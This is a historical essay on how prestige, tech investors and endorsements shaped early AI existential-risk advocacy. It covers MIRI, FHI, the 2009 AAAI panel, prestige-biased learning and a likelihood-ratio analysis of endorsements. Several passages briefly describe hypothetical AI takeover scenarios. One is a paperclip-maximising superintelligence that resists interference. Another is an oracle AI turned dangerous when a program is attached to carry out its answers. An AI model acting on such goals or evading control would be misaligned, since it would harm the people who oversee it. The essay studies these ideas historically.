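# Academic prestige, tech investors and endorsements in early AI risk advocacy

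## The early advocates and why few experts listened

Between about 2000 and 2016, early AI risk advocates tried to persuade scientists, donors and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. At first there were only a few advocates, and AI researchers mostly ignored them. By 2016 the cause had institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, a bestselling book and millions of dollars in research grants. Professors, technology investors and famous people contributed to that change. They brought prestige, which makes others listen to a person or institution before checking what they say. Some gave endorsements, stating on the record that they agreed with a specific claim or backed a specific organisation. Others were more loosely associated with the cause, through speaking at an event, sitting on an advisory board or giving money without stating their reasons.

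The argument is older than the organisations that took it up. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". Six years earlier Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had named both utopia and the extermination of the human race as possible outcomes, and had thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, built on that last point in the 2000s. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual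 task, need not share human goals, because skill at planning and prediction can serve any goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only task is making paperclips. It would have a reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Advocates class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

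Four organisations matter most to the story. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with a small part of a large gift from the entrepreneur James Martin. FHI closed in April 2024. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn drew up plans for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Tallinn and three others.

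### From the mailing lists

Several of these people knew one another from the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists. Transhumanists hope to extend human lifespan and ability through technology, for instance by freezing the dead for later revival. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the rise and fall of FHI, Ough (2025) counts Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the Extropians, along with two early FHI recruits, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. Bostrom had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

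Yudkowsky went on to start his own mailing lists, and Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the dates. A list for "Singularitarians" opened in March 1999, named after the Singularity, the supposed moment when smarter-than-human machines make the pace of change incomprehensible. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to that list and two others, including the Extropians' list. SL4 (for "Shock Level Four") began in February, and the institute followed in July.

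At this stage the institute planned to build such a machine. It stated in its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 that its purpose was to create a friendly, self-improving AI. In 2001 it announced a programming language, Flare, to help with the work, but abandoned it in 2003. Yudkowsky came to think only during those years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The organisation later became known for warning about the technology it had set out to build. Starting with that aim, three founders and no laboratory is unlikely to have helped it persuade professors.

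The founders' credentials did not persuade experts either. Yudkowsky had left high school to study alone, had no degree, and published on mailing lists and the institute's own website, while AI researchers published in journals and conference proceedings. Bostrom had many degrees, but his postgraduate ones were in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and the study of the gravest risks to humanity was not yet an academic discipline in which anyone could be an expert. According to Ough, Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia through the research that he and Bostrom eventually wrote together.

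Another reason few experts listened was that the idea was associated with science fiction and belief in a coming "singularity". Vernor Vinge, who did most to spread that word, was a computer scientist and mathematician but also a novelist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity's best-known enthusiast, predicted that it would happen in 2045. Most people knew of runaway machines from *2001* or the *Terminator* films. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, the Christian expectation that the faithful will be carried up to heaven. He helped to found CSER nine years later.

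The field's own history gave AI researchers another reason for caution. Funders had withdrawn in the mid-1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, after the field's leaders promised more than their programs could do. People in the field call these slumps "AI winters". A scientist who had lived through one had good cause to avoid talk of machines that would soon outthink everyone.

The advocates' low standing has no bearing on whether their argument was right, but the argument also had weaknesses of its own. Burden et al., who are sympathetic to the cause, call Rees's scepticism perfectly reasonable because the early claims had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. They also point to a weakness in the later, more careful versions, which treat a superintelligence as a machine that always picks the action with the highest expected value. People are intelligent and do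 not obviously behave like that, so it is unclear that a very capable machine must. An AI researcher in 2005 could have set the argument aside on those grounds without considering the advocates' credentials. Experts did not ignore the advocates entirely, however. In December 2009, the third edition of the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky and mentioned friendly AI.

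### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

By then the profession had given its own answer. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Horvitz later said that the association would have had to make some statement eventually, given the growing noise from technologists and from people worried about intelligent machines.

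AAAI lists 25 members of the group, including its chairs, among them eminent researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Margaret Boden, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or FHI was a member. After some months of email and telephone calls, nineteen of the members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the parallel but did not want to overstate it. The biologists had urgent new powers to deal with and a moratorium in force, while the chairs said AI scientists were openly a little disappointed with their field's progress.

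One of the panel's three subgroups took up the advocates' subject. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panellists still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do, and some of them wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The subgroup also advised scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were improbable, explain why they themselves felt comfortable, and direct attention to shorter-term problems. The other subgroups dealt with those shorter-term problems, including privacy, programs that can explain their reasoning, criminals who might put machine learning into computer viruses, legal liability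 for autonomous systems, and machines that feign emotions.

The report is weaker evidence about AI risk than the panel's membership suggests. It records that the experts were comfortable but includes hardly any of their reasoning, so outsiders had little basis for judging their conclusion. It gives no probability and does not address the claim that a capable machine might have the wrong goals. The chairs trace the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films, and they mention neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom.

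The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. David McAllester, of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on control. That summer the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009) reported a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity*. McAllester said that machines would definitely outthink people eventually, perhaps within a couple of decades. He expected two milestones, computers that people can easily converse with and then a "chain reaction" in which a computer improves itself over and over. The second is Good's intelligence explosion. Fortnow himself thought it would never happen. A blog post's account of a conversation is weak evidence, but it suggests that the subgroup's chair was less sceptical than its summary.

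Newspapers told the story differently again. The New York Times (2009), in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, opened with computer scientists "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and debating limits on research. Later in the article, it reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence, and that Horvitz, like Rees, compared the Singularity to the Rapture. In Britain, Arlidge (2009), in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, described a "secret meeting" of scientists who feared being outsmarted, but reported only much further down that those scientists thought fears of a singularity fanciful. Fortnow found the *New York Times* version, which had made the front page, a bit like bad science fiction. The episode is an early sign of how prestige affects press coverage. A meeting of distinguished scientists at a famous place to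 talk about machines getting out of hand was enough for an alarming headline, even though most of them had concluded that there was little to be alarmed about.

The panel seems never to have published a final report. When Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted its findings in a scholarly collection on the singularity, they still used the *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced that project, a long-running series of assessments of AI's effects on society, back to the panel. In March 2025, AAAI published a report on 17 topics from another presidential panel, on the future of AI research. The first in a series of video discussions among that panel's members was about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, according to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on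 the future of AI research* (2025).

### Why standing matters to a new idea

Most people who heard about AI risk in 2009 could not evaluate the argument themselves, so they had to judge it by who made it. Anthropologists and sociologists have studied how people make such judgments.

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) describes how learners find the most skilled person to copy. Skill is often hard to see directly, since even a good hunter comes home empty-handed on many days. But people who have found a good teacher tend to show it by watching closely, doing favours and giving way so that they can stay near. A newcomer can therefore look for the person to whom others defer instead of assessing skill directly. This is prestige-biased learning. Henrich and Gil-White sharply distinguish prestige, which rests on freely given deference, from dominance, which rests on force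 or the threat of it.

Two features of the theory matter for AI risk. First, people can rely on outward marks of prestige instead of observing whom others defer to. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, includes academic titles from universities such as Oxford or Harvard among these marks. Second, successful people gain influence over matters outside their competence. Learners can't be sure which of a great hunter's habits bring in game, so they copy all of them, including the use of a magic charm. An astronomer's opinion of AI can carry weight for the same reason.

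The experimental evidence for the theory is mixed. In one experiment that Jiménez and Mesoudi describe, players of a computer game designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons and could see how long other players had spent looking at each of four rival designs. They copied the much-viewed designs more often. In the third season they could also see the designs' scores, and they used both kinds of information about equally, although popularity had no connection with success in this game. They may have kept using viewing times out of habit. In another experiment, young children were no more likely to copy a model whom bystanders watched than one whom bystanders ignored. Field studies also disagree on whether prestige tracks skill. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, a hunter's reputation predicted aim and strength with a bow, but among the Tsimane of Bolivia, personal prestige had no significant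 link to knowledge of medicinal plants. People do use deference as a cue, but Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that nobody can yet say with confidence how well prestige and skill go together.

In a 1968 article drawing on interviews with Nobel laureates, the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition in science compounds. He named this the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew that to everyone who has, more will be given. When a famous and an unknown scientist make comparable contributions, the famous one gets more of the credit, and colleagues are more likely to notice and read the famous one's work. Merton saw some use in this, since no one can read everything and a known name helps readers choose, but it is a barrier for someone without a reputation. Yudkowsky's papers could have been excellent and still gone unread by the people best able to judge them.

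Merton's effect concerns individuals. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, ask how groups change what a field believes. Such a movement, in their definition, is an organised, collective push for a programme of ideas that the field finds contentious, and it is political because success would shift attention, money and posts from some people to others. They offer four propositions:

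- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the ideas that dominate their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get at key resources, which include money, jobs and intellectual prestige.
- It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with possible recruits.
- Its success depends on framing its ideas so that they fit the concerns of people already in the field.

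Frickel and Gross's list is a good guide to what the AI risk advocates lacked in 2005, which was nearly everything on it. But the proposition about high-status intellectuals fits them badly, because it concerns how movements begin, and this one began without such people and had to recruit them later. Frickel and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point that suited the cases they knew, so one exception does little to weaken the theory.

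The advocates had read the theory. In July 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, set out all four propositions in an interview with Frickel, which MIRI published as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). Frickel said that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is comforting but largely mistaken. Good ideas are necessary, he said, but the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. The interview shows that MIRI's leadership was thinking about academic standing as something a movement can organise to get, though it came late in the period and so doesn't prove that anyone there had used the theory as a plan.

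Huw Price first used the phrase "reputation trap" in 2015, about cold fusion. It describes a topic with such a bad name that anyone who looks into it with an open mind risks sharing the disgrace. Others stay away to protect their reputations. Those who do study the topic may have evidence, but their colleagues already think them disreputable and will not look at it. The lack of respectable work then counts as a further reason to ignore the topic.

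AI risk was only partly in such a trap. The AAAI panel doesn't fit the pattern well, because its 25 prominent scientists discussed the intelligence explosion, some asked for more work on it, and none became an outcast. It may have helped that they were responding to public anxiety as a scientific society, and that they ended up sceptical. A young researcher proposing a thesis on the same question would have faced a different risk.

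Cold fusion itself shows the trouble with the idea. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, admits that a reactor that looked promising in 2015 inspired little confidence by the end of 2017, and a $10 million Google research programme found no sign of cold fusion in its classic form. Price still expects some version of the field to become respectable. But a bad reputation is sometimes deserved, and a trap and a sound dismissal are hard to tell apart from outside. Price grants that such barriers keep researchers in ordinary science from wasting their time, and that far more fringe ideas have failed than have been vindicated. The case for making an exception is that wrongly dismissing a real danger could mean losing everything, while studying an imaginary one wastes some money and effort.

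That reasoning lay behind CSER. In the spring of 2012 Price told Rees that some of the topics they had in mind for the centre seemed "a bit flakey", and Rees answered that this was why the project mattered. They decided that CSER could act as a "reputational counterweight", using the names of Cambridge and its own distinguished supporters to make neglected risks more respectable, so that researchers could find out which deserved attention. Eleven years later Price (2023) wrote in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the people worried about AI included many of the field's leading scientists and were "not fringe figures". He was complaining about *Nature*, whose editors had that summer dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

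## What an endorsement tells an outsider

CSER's founders hoped that respected names would change how outsiders saw neglected risks. How far such names ought to change anyone's mind is a separate question. An endorsement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the endorser is more likely to give it if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this:

P(endorses | claim true) / P(endorses | claim false)

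Here P means probability and the upright bar means "given". A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 makes no difference. An outsider multiplies the ratio by the odds they gave the claim before the endorsement. Someone who thought the claim had a one in ten chance of being true gave it odds of 1 to 9. An endorsement with a ratio of 4 raises those odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

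The formula does not include the endorser's eminence. An endorsement from a Nobel laureate who signs every petition has a ratio close to 1, while one from an obscure engineer who endorses few claims, most of them true, may have a high ratio. Eminence matters only if eminent people are better than others at telling true claims from false ones, which is plausible within their own field and doubtful outside it.

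### Forty eminent people

Suppose a small organisation asks 40 eminent people to endorse a claim. Each person, deciding independently, would endorse a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.05. Both figures are low because busy people turn down most requests whatever their merits. An outsider who initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true then learns one of the following facts.

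| What the outsider learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| One person, picked in advance, endorsed the claim | 4 | 31% |
| At least one of the forty endorsed it | about 1.15 | 11% |
| Exactly 8 of the forty endorsed it | about 270 | 97% |
| Exactly 2 of the forty endorsed it | about 0.02 | 0.3% |

Learning that at least one of forty eminent people endorsed a claim is almost no evidence that it is true, because the organisation would probably have a name to show either way. If the claim is true, at least one person is almost certain to endorse it. If it is false and each person has a 5% chance of endorsing it, the chance that all forty refuse is 0.95^40, or about 13%, so the organisation still finds a supporter 87% of the time.

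The exact counts carry more information because they include the refusals. Each endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. One refusal changes the odds only slightly, but 38 refusals far outweigh two endorsements. If the claim were false, the organisation would get two endorsements out of forty on average. In this example, four or fewer endorsements lower the odds, and five or more raise them.

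Organisations publish the names of people who said yes but rarely say how many they asked. Without that number, an outsider can't tell a good result from a bad one. If the organisation had approached only four people and two had agreed, the ratio would be about 11 instead of 0.02. People who were never asked don't count as refusals.

In real cases, nobody knows the true probabilities, and an organisation may approach people it already expects to agree. It also matters which claim a person endorses, because support for "advanced AI could endanger humanity" may be little evidence for "this institute can do something about it", and vice versa.

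### Copied opinions

The ratio of 270 depends on the forty people making up their minds independently. In *Experts* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman examined what happens when people don't. He wanted to know how a layperson could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. The layperson can listen to their arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, look at credentials, ask about interests and biases, or check past records. Counting is the easiest of these, but Goldman thought it could badly mislead.

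His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The ratio for the guru and one follower together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by the probability that the follower agrees with the guru when the claim is true, divided by the probability that the follower agrees when it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so both probabilities are 1, and adding one such follower or a thousand leaves the ratio unchanged.

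A follower who goes along with the guru only 40% of the time still adds nothing if the figure is 40% for true and false claims alike. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the invented example, if eight people picked in advance all endorse the claim independently, their combined ratio is more than 65,000. If seven of them would have agreed with the eighth whether or not the claim was true, the combined ratio is 4.

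Goldman accepted that the number of people who hold a view can sometimes count as evidence for it. A second opinion adds something if its holder would sometimes have noticed the first person's mistake. The two may have worked separately, like eyewitnesses standing in different places, or the second may have learned of the claim from the first but then looked for objections and found answers to them. Most people who came to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky or Bostrom could be independent only in the second, weaker way.

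Barnett (2019) argues in *Belief Dependence* that if an observer could have predicted with certainty that two people, or twenty, would agree, their shared opinion is worth no more than the opinion of one of them alone. On this view, someone who is enthusiastic about every ambitious technology adds little by praising one more.

In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. According to Alves and Posselt's survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady objects that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they measure what it is rational to believe on given evidence and so can change as the layperson learns more. Suppose several sensible people know a weather forecaster's record and repeat the forecast.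 Even if they are poor meteorologists, they may be good at judging forecasters, so a newcomer who hears them has learned something about this one.

Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. In a review of Coady's later book, *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust. But Alexandra does not accept Coady's similar defence of rumour, because people who share false beliefs will find false stories plausible and pass them on.

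A numerical example helps to reconcile Goldman and Coady. Suppose the guru is equally likely to be a good judge, with the ratio of 4 used above, or someone who endorses true and false claims equally often, say one time in eight. For an outsider who can't tell which, the guru's endorsement has a ratio of only about 1.9. If the outsider then learns that the followers follow only good judges, the ratio rises to 4. It can't go higher, because the followers have examined the guru and not the claim. So Coady is right that followers can add something, but the amount is limited and depends on how well they choose whom to follow.

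There is some evidence that ordinary people can allow for copying between sources. In *Belief revision in a micro-social network*, an experiment using a political scenario, adults distinguished the value of dependent and independent sources, although they treated what others told them as much weaker evidence than their own experience. A charity's list of supporters is harder to judge because it does not show who persuaded whom.

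### The interviews of 2011

In 2011 the charity evaluator GiveWell applied something like this test to the Singularity Institute's supporters. GiveWell had until then concentrated on areas such as international aid, but people kept asking it to assess the institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and other institute staff that February and wrote up the conversation with their corrections.

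Karnofsky accepted that an AI with the wrong goals was an existential risk and that a friendly one would be enormously valuable. He doubted that the institute's work would help to bring about a friendly one, but he knew so little about AI that he gave his doubts little weight and looked instead to people who should know more. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the people he knew personally who seemed best able to judge the arguments disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. He told the staff that many impressive people had loose ties to the institute, such as speaking at its conference, the Singularity Summit, but that few of them explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

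The institute's staff replied that Karnofsky might not know about all their endorsers. The two biggest were probably Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder who had given them $250,000 over the previous year, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who would soon help found CSER. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He had found none, and was now a donor and open supporter. Karnofsky knew about Thiel but not Tallinn, and thought talking to Tallinn might help change his mind.

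The staff also spoke frankly about wanting more prestige. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the institute's ideas into academic journals, partly to "improve our prestige". Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, hoped to assemble a panel of recognisable experts to interpret research on popular subjects such as diet. The panel would be useful in itself and would also show that the institute was good at making sense of the world.

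Karnofsky wanted more than endorsements. He argued that if the staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn it into something that would impress outsiders, such as patents, commercial products or publications outside philosophy. They answered that they had often changed direction. Flare, the abandoned programming language, might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. They were also wary of products, because publishing anything useful for building general AI could speed up the development of dangerous general AI. Karnofsky suggested harmless products such as speech recognition or translation software, but they disagreed.

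Neither side accepted the argument that even a tiny chance of saving the world would justify a donation, so the institute's credibility and endorsements mattered.

Karnofsky called Tallinn on 10 May, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined them. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of its research output. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem, which he had first heard about from the institute. When Karnofsky said he was struggling to evaluate the team, Tallinn cited his lifetime of programming and vouched that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problems that people would need to solve before building safe general AI.

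Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI [artificial general intelligence] disaster" in double digits. He said that, with those odds, humanity was like a patient with a terminal disease, and asking the institute for saleable products was like requiring a cure to have some other use. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky, however annoying it was to admit that Yudkowsky was right.

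Tallinn had compared the work to defusing a bomb, but Amodei was not persuaded. He replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He thought the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to whatever actually happened.

### The 2012 critique and the replies

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, the discussion site where many of the institute's supporters gathered. He declined to recommend the institute and argued that donors would probably help its mission more by withholding their money for the time being. Most of the post was about AI. He thought that a machine built to pursue even carefully chosen goals would be extremely dangerous, and that the institute had neglected a safer kind of software that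 only gives people information, as Google Maps does. He also thought the institute's picture of the future was too specific to be likely. The rest of the post was about the organisation, including its loss of $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

One complaint in that second part was headed "Lack of impressive endorsements". Karnofsky wrote that the institute's claims had such enormous implications that it should have won better endorsements if it had argued them well. People had pointed him to Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil, the singularity enthusiast. He had found no on-record statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views, and after watching them speak at Singularity Summits he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fit poorly with the view that general AI would be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil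 seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions rather than a theory of friendliness. Karnofsky thought they might support the institute because they liked the Summit or wanted more public interest in ambitious technology. Clear endorsements of its arguments from them would have shifted his view "somewhat".

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, replied in July. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) called the complaint about endorsements "generally true", despite three "celebrity endorsements" on the institute's new donations page. He was prouder that Russell and Norvig's textbook gave several pages to AI risk while ignoring the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. He said the institute had no impressive endorsements because, to his knowledge, it hadn't tried very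 hard to get them, and that he was changing that.

That explanation does not fit well with the February 2011 interview, in which the staff told Karnofsky that they were already working to gain more prestigious affiliations. Muehlhauser was not in charge then, but the interview suggests that the institute had looked for such support with little success, whereas the explanation suggests that it had barely looked. If it had barely looked, the lack of support would be much weaker evidence against it.

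Karnofsky answered in a comment that explained why his standard was so high, though he did not return to endorsements as such. An organisation with one narrow task can promise specific results that donors can check. The institute's replies made its mission sound much broader, covering almost anything that might reduce the danger from AI. That gave donors less to check, so the institute's people had to be more impressive. Muehlhauser had listed the Summit, Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and his Harry Potter novel as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough. He also thought the institute should be compared with every charity that asks for donations, not just the few that worked on AI risk.

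This is a reasonable standard for a donor choosing among many charities. It is less useful to someone who only wants to know whether AI is dangerous, because an unimpressive organisation can be right about its subject. Karnofsky treated the two questions separately. In the same post he called reducing the risk of human extinction a relatively promising cause, and he later directed large sums to AI safety work.

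### Endorsements, associations and independence

Most of the ties in this episode were associations. A speaker at the Singularity Summit had agreed to give a talk, and the institute's advisers had agreed to let it use their names. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser recalled telephoning the advisers when he took over. Most said it was nice to hear from him, because nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. An outsider who saw an eminent adviser's name on the website might have assumed the adviser had examined the institute's work and approved of it.

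Thiel's support is harder to interpret. A large gift costs more than a speech, so it is better evidence that the giver sees something worthwhile in the recipient. But in 2012 Karnofsky could find no public statement of what Thiel saw in the institute, and the gift has several possible explanations. Someone who wanted to encourage bold technology could have given the same amount whether or not AI was dangerous, so as evidence of danger the gift had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Kurzweil's association with the institute was weaker evidence still, and if Karnofsky understood Kurzweil's talks correctly, Kurzweil's opinion was evidence against the institute's specific views.

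Russell and Norvig were experts in AI, and they thought students should know about the argument, which is some evidence that it deserved attention. But discussing an idea in a textbook does not mean agreeing with it, much less recommending a donation. Looks, also an expert, came closer to an endorsement, but Karnofsky got the remark second-hand, and Looks was praising Yudkowsky's advice to developers, not the institute's plans.

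Tallinn gave the only full endorsement that Karnofsky was able to question. He clearly believed that AI could kill everyone, but he gave little support for the claim that the institute could prevent it. He offered his impression of the staff's intelligence and admitted that he knew little about their research.

Tallinn's belief was not fully independent, since he had learned of the problem from the people he was endorsing. But he didn't follow them blindly. He searched for rebuttals to find the institute's mistake, if there was one, and Goldman thinks a person who learns of a claim from someone else can still add evidence this way. Tallinn also seems to have reasoned in a way Goldman allows for laypeople, by drawing conclusions from a debate in which one side answers every objection and the other side can't.

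A search for rebuttals works only if somebody has prepared one. Karnofsky had already told the staff that he too had seen few conclusive answers to their arguments, but that this could be because the people best placed to answer were ignoring them. An AI researcher whom Tallinn approached in 2010 might have had no reply ready because the subject had never seemed worth much thought.

In emails after the telephone call, Karnofsky proposed a machine that only predicts the results of possible actions and reports them to people. He suggested it might become far better than humans at this overnight, as computers did at arithmetic, without ever rewriting its own code. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he "hadn't even considered". The next day he replied that a machine weaker than its makers at predicting the effects of changes to itself would be no great leap, while a stronger one might go on to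 improve itself. Even if the stronger machine didn't, anyone could make it dangerous by attaching a simple program that repeatedly queried it for ways to reach some destructive goal and then carried them out. They argued for several more days without agreeing, and Tallinn hoped to put Karnofsky's points to Bostrom the following week.

The exchange can support either view of Tallinn. He took a new objection seriously and worked out a reply in a day, which an unthinking follower would not have done. But several days of asking around Silicon Valley had not turned up this objection, even though an outsider who knew little about AI could think of it, and Tallinn planned to ask another leading advocate of the idea for help with it. His endorsement deserved some weight, but less than that of an AI expert who had reached the same view independently.

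Nobody recorded how many eminent people the institute had approached, so the weight of the endorsements as a whole cannot be reliably quantified. If Muehlhauser was right that it had hardly asked anyone, the silence of most AI researchers was weak evidence against its claims. It was still some evidence, because distinguished people had been speaking at the Summit for several years. They had at least come across the argument, and any of them could have publicly agreed with it.

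Karnofsky thanked nine people for commenting on a draft of the 2012 post, but added that this did not mean they agreed with him. The nine included Amodei and Cari Tuna, who later became one of the largest donors to AI safety work.

### Seeking recognition as a check on self-deception

Karnofsky also cared about endorsements and achievements because pursuing them would be good for the institute itself. A business that makes bad products loses customers, but a charity can fail for years without finding out. The institute was especially at risk of this because its central prediction might take decades to test and its staff and supporters believed they were unusually rational. Karnofsky thought they often blamed disagreement on other people's inferior reasoning when they should have sharpened or re-examined their own arguments. Trying to win over impressive outsiders would hold them accountable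 to something other than their own intuitions.

This criticism has considerable merit. If a group recruits people who already agree with it, their agreement adds very little evidence, by Goldman's reasoning. An outsider who came to the subject independently is more likely to notice a mistake. Muehlhauser accepted part of the criticism in his reply, writing that people at the institute, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had often been quite irrational about running an organisation.

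But the check works only if outsiders respond differently to good and bad work, and they may hardly respond at all to an unknown group with a strange idea. In another invented example, eminent people endorse such a group 2% of the time when it is right and 1% of the time when it is wrong. Twenty refusals in a row are then about 0.8 times as likely if the group is right as if it is wrong, so the group learns little from them. This is how Merton's problem of the unknown scientist affects the scientist, who lacks the useful feedback that established researchers get because their peers read them.

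Commercial success is a flawed test for a different reason. A translation program that sold well would have shown that the institute's staff were competent programmers, which Karnofsky had reason to doubt, but not that superintelligence was dangerous or that they knew how to make it safe. Muehlhauser objected that commercial products would mostly distract from the institute's main work, though he agreed that it should test itself wherever it could. He cited Bostrom's institute at Oxford as proof that people working on very long-term questions could still earn outside recognition, through peer-reviewed papers and awards. Peer review is probably a better test than commercial success, because referees have to read the argument and can reject it.

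A group can also easily collect endorsements in a way that removes their value as a check. If it wants names, it will be tempted to approach sympathetic people, ask them to agree to something vague, and disregard the refusals, which produces an impressive list but teaches the group nothing. Karnofsky's argument applies better to the process of asking for endorsements than to the resulting list. A group that approached its most knowledgeable critics, recorded their answers and changed its plans accordingly would be testing itself even if none of them endorsed it.

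The institute's experience fits this, although it is only one case and the account comes from Muehlhauser, who ran it. Within months of taking over, he had introduced a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and closer monitoring of the bank accounts. He said he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. Some of the changes were basic ones that he traced to a beginner's guide to running non-profits. These changes began before Karnofsky's post, and Muehlhauser did not credit the 2011 interview for them, so they can't show that wanting endorsements improved anything.

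Karnofsky's post was a harder test than any celebrity could have set. He listed his objections and promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute's director or board endorsed them. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both replied that summer. They accepted some of his criticisms of how the institute had run itself and explained its arguments, but almost none of his criticisms of the arguments themselves. Karnofsky still did not recommend the institute.

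## Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Summits

The institute could carry on without GiveWell's recommendation because it already had a few rich supporters. Peter Thiel was the most important of them in the early years. After PayPal, he had made the first outside investment in Facebook. On 20 December 2005, he offered to match gifts to the institute up to $100,000. According to Timelines, the fundraiser reached that limit within two months, and Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006.

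### Money and a name to cite

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, and Thiel's $250,000 made up 36% to 50% of that. Karnofsky (2011) also noted that the four full-time employees' salaries ranged from $36,000 for Anna Salamon to $80,000 for Yudkowsky. They totaled about $226,000, which Thiel's gift could have covered.

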